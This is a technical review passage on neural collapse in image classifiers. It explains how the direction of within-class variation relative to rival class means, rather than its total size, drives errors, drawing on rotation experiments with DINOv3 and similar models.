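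Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for "collapse", so the word covers very different amounts of variation. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that in the original experiments of Papyan and colleagues, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was about 0.0001 for MNIST but above 1 for ImageNet. It adds that a ResNet18 has about as much variation on CIFAR-10 test images, which supposedly have not collapsed, as a ResNet152 has on its ImageNet training images.

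Collapse on the training images is also a poor predictor of errors on new ones. The review describes a ResNet-18 that collapsed after training on CIFAR-10 with random labels, which a network can only memorise. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) added a term to the loss that prevented a ResNet-18 from collapsing on CIFAR-10, and the network classified new images as well as it did without the term. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that collapse and a low test error occur together in a three-layer network, but the proof assumes that flat boundaries can already separate the classes in the input, which is far from true of photographs of cats and dogs.

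### Variation along the line between two class means

These ratios count variation in every direction, but only some of it can cause errors. In the model of two perpendicular comets, the ratio used by Hui and colleagues is 0.83. Suppose we rotate the long spread of each class into a third dimension, perpendicular to both class means, leaving the noise unchanged. The class means and total variance stay the same, so the ratio is still 0.83. But the error rate falls from 5.6 per cent to 0.02 per cent, because the long spread no longer moves points towards the other class.

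Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, measure only the variation that matters for a given pair:

directional variance V = (variance of the class along the line between the two means) / (squared distance between the means)

A classifier that picks the nearer class mean makes an error only if an image deviates from its own class mean, along the line between the two means, by more than half the distance between them. For a cloud of any shape, a standard inequality limits the share of such images to at most 4V/(1 + 4V). For the perpendicular comets, V is 0.10, so the limit is 29 per cent, while the actual share is 5.6 per cent. If the long spread is turned into the third dimension, V is 0.02.

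Classes that are each stretched along their own direction do badly on this measure when those directions are at right angles. The line between their means runs at 45 degrees to both directions, so half of each class's variance along its long axis falls along that line.

Luthra and colleagues studied self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels. In these networks, the directional variance fell sharply during training, even when the total within-class variance stayed large. A network can therefore reduce the overlap between classes without shrinking their clouds in every direction.

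### Rotating the variation within each class

In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) tested directly whether the direction of within-class variation causes errors. They examined 36 pretrained models (15 for images, 18 for text and 3 for sound) and tested the image models on the thousand classes of ImageNet. Their main example is DINOv3 7B, a self-supervised vision transformer with seven billion parameters that represents each image with 4,096 numbers. Only three of the 15 image models learned from class labels, so most of this evidence concerns image representations in general rather than ordinary classifiers.

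Avidan and colleagues rescaled every unit to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They then computed the dot product of each image's activations with the direction of every class mean, and assigned the image to the class with the largest dot product. They left each image out when computing the mean of its own class.

A trained linear readout was only slightly more accurate than this simple rule. On a held-out tenth of the images, its accuracy was 3 percentage points higher for DINOv3 7B and 4.7 points higher on average across the image models. The rule misclassified 14.5 per cent of images with DINOv3 7B, so a trained readout would probably still make most of those errors.

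Two quantities describe the cloud of each class:

radius² = (average squared distance from the class mean) / (squared length of the class mean)

variance fraction along another class's mean = (variance in the direction of that mean) / (total variance of the cloud)

This radius is different from the manifold radius used to calculate capacity, which depends only on a cloud's anchor points. In DINOv3 7B, the average radius is 1.5. A typical image is therefore further from its class mean than the class mean is from the origin, which means the clouds are very far from collapse.

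A radius of 1.5 would cause few errors if the variation were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions. The standard deviation in any one direction would then be 1/64 of the total, or about 2 per cent of the length of the class mean. Avidan and colleagues calculate that evenly spread clouds would need a radius of around 20 before errors became common.

In DINOv3 7B, the radii of real classes all lay between 0.4 and 4.3, and average accuracy fell from 100 to 61 per cent as the radius grew. But the radius alone does not determine how often the network confuses a class with others. Among the 89 classes with a radius between 1.2 and 1.3, accuracy ranged from 61.8 to 99.6 per cent.

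Avidan and colleagues then rotated the images of each class around their class mean, using a different random rotation for each class. The rotations preserve the distance of each image from its class mean, the distances between images of the same class and the angles between class means. They change only the direction of the within-class variation relative to the class means. Accuracy rose from 85.5 to 100 per cent.

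| Image model | Training | Accuracy before rotation | Accuracy after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 7B | Without labels | 85.5% | 100% |
| DINOv3 ConvNeXt-L | Without labels | 81.4% | 100% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | With captions | 79.2% | 99.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | With class labels | 85.3% | 100% |

The errors therefore depend on variation that points towards other classes, as in the three-dimensional version of the comet model. The rotation helps explain the errors, but it cannot be used to improve a classifier, because choosing the right rotation for an image requires knowing its class.

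*Under the Hood of Neural Networks* describes a cruder experiment in the opposite direction, on a small network trained to recognise handwritten Japanese characters. Switching off some filters in its first layer caused many errors, mostly in one class. In two-dimensional plots, the classes stayed about as separate as before at every layer except the output, where the misclassified images no longer formed separate clusters. A change that is hard to see in the middle layers can evidently still make classes overlap at the output. But such plots can distort distances, so this is weaker evidence than the rotation.

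Variation within a class can align with the class's own mean without doing harm. In 93 per cent of the classes in DINOv3 7B, the variation was larger along the class's own mean than along any other class mean. Average accuracy was 87.4 per cent in those classes and 60.1 per cent in the remaining 70. Avidan and colleagues also stretched the within-class variation until it was much larger than the class means. Accuracy fell no lower than 39 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. This is probably because stretching moves images that lie beyond their class mean further out in the correct direction, while it moves those on the inner side back through the core.

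### A few rivals for each class

Most of the overlap involves only a few other classes. For each image, Avidan and colleagues recorded the highest-scoring wrong class. In DINOv3 7B, this was the same class for more than half of the roughly 1,300 images in a class, on average. About 14 classes accounted for 90 per cent of the images, and only 67 of the 999 other classes were ever the highest-scoring wrong class.

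They also ranked each class's rivals by the fraction of variance along the rivals' means and kept only the highest-ranked ones as options. With six rivals, accuracy was within 3 percentage points of its value for all thousand classes, and with 37 it was within 1 point.

Some of these rivals look like the class itself, and others tend to appear in the same photographs. The leopard's strongest rivals include the snow leopard, the jaguar and the cheetah. The king crab's include three other crabs, the American lobster and the plate, and the flute's include the stage. A photograph of a crab on a plate contains both objects, so if its representation lies partly in the direction of the plate class, the network may have represented the picture accurately.

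The variation along these directions also has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. In the tail fitted to DINOv3 7B, doubling the distance from the centre leaves about one eleventh as many images beyond it. In a bell curve, doubling the distance from 3 to 6 standard deviations leaves less than a millionth as many. Heavy tails could explain confident errors like those of the VGG, where an image lies far out in the direction of the wrong class, but Avidan and colleagues did not examine that network.

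### Whether the angles between class means still matter

Avidan and colleagues conclude that correlations between class means have only a minor effect on accuracy. Their main evidence is that accuracy barely changed when they also rotated each class as a whole around the origin, so that the class means pointed in random directions. However, they did this after the within-class rotation, which had already removed every error at the clouds' natural size. To get errors again, they had to enlarge the clouds to many times that size, with variation spread evenly over all directions. Each class then overlapped hundreds of others about equally, so a few unusually close class means could make little difference. The test therefore does not show how much those class means affect accuracy in the original representation.

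Their other evidence comes from comparing two ways of ranking rivals. When they ranked rivals by how close their class means were, the image models needed a median of 76 rivals to come within 1 percentage point of full accuracy, compared with 47 when they ranked by variance fraction. But to come within 5 points, both rankings needed 14 rivals across all 36 models. The closeness of class means therefore identifies the main rivals well, but the minor ones less well.

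The means of the hardest rivals are also far from orthogonal. The table shows averages over all classes for six DINOv3 models, from the smallest to the largest. A class's hardest rival is the one with the largest variance fraction. The fourth column is the standard deviation along the class's own mean divided by the standard deviation along the rival's mean.

| DINOv3 model | Radius | Cosine with hardest rival | Own spread / rival spread | Accuracy |
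|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 1.68 | 0.574 | 1.06 | 70.6% |
| ViT-S+ | 1.60 | 0.555 | 1.09 | 73.8% |
| ViT-B | 1.52 | 0.542 | 1.19 | 79.4% |
| ViT-L | 1.39 | 0.447 | 1.36 | 84.5% |
| ViT-H+ | 1.29 | 0.236 | 1.59 | 85.5% |
| ViT-7B | 1.50 | 0.289 | 2.01 | 85.5% |

The average cosine with the hardest rival is between 0.24 and 0.57, or angles of 76 to 55 degrees, compared with just over 90 in a simplex arrangement. Averaging over all pairs of classes would largely hide this closeness. Accuracy generally rises as the cosine falls, but the other quantities change too, so we can't tell from the table how much the cosine contributes.

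A calculation with a single rival gives a rough idea. Take the length of the class mean as 1, and let g be its cosine with the rival's mean. Before any variation, an image scores 1 for its own class and g for the rival, so its lead is 1 - g. Within-class variation adds R × σ₁ × s₁ to its own score and R × σ₂ × s₂ to the rival's. Here R is the radius, σ₁ and σ₂ are the square roots of the two variance fractions, and s₁ and s₂ are random numbers with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ. The lead therefore has a standard deviation of

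R × √(σ₁² + σ₂² - 2ρσ₁σ₂)

If s₁ and s₂ follow a joint bell curve, the accuracy is

Φ( (1 - g) / (R × √(σ₁² + σ₂² - 2ρσ₁σ₂)) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x standard deviations. For DINOv3 7B, the averages are R = 1.50, σ₁ = 0.241, σ₂ = 0.120, ρ = 0.038 and g = 0.289. The lead is then 0.711 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.398, which gives an error rate of about 3.7 per cent. If g were 0 and nothing else changed, the error rate would be about 0.6 per cent.

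The same formula explains why the rotation experiment made the angles look unimportant. If the variation were evenly spread, σ₁ and σ₂ would both be about 0.016, and the standard deviation of the lead about 0.033. The average lead of 0.711 would then be more than 21 standard deviations above zero, so errors would be practically impossible even with g at 0.289. The cosine matters only when some of the within-class variation points towards the rival. When it does, the cosine can change the error rate about sixfold.

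These error rates are only illustrative, and the real model is wrong on 14.5 per cent of images. The calculation uses averages over classes that differ widely, includes only one rival and ignores heavy tails. Avidan and colleagues' full theory includes 20 rivals, but it still underestimated the error rate until they enlarged the radius to allow for the tails, by a factor of 1.316 for DINOv3 7B. With that factor, the one-rival error rate is 8.7 per cent at the measured cosine and 2.8 per cent at a cosine of zero, which is still a threefold difference.

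The comparison also assumes that the cosine can change while the share of within-class variation along each of the two directions stays fixed. Turning one class mean away from the other would probably change that share too, so the real effect could be larger or smaller.
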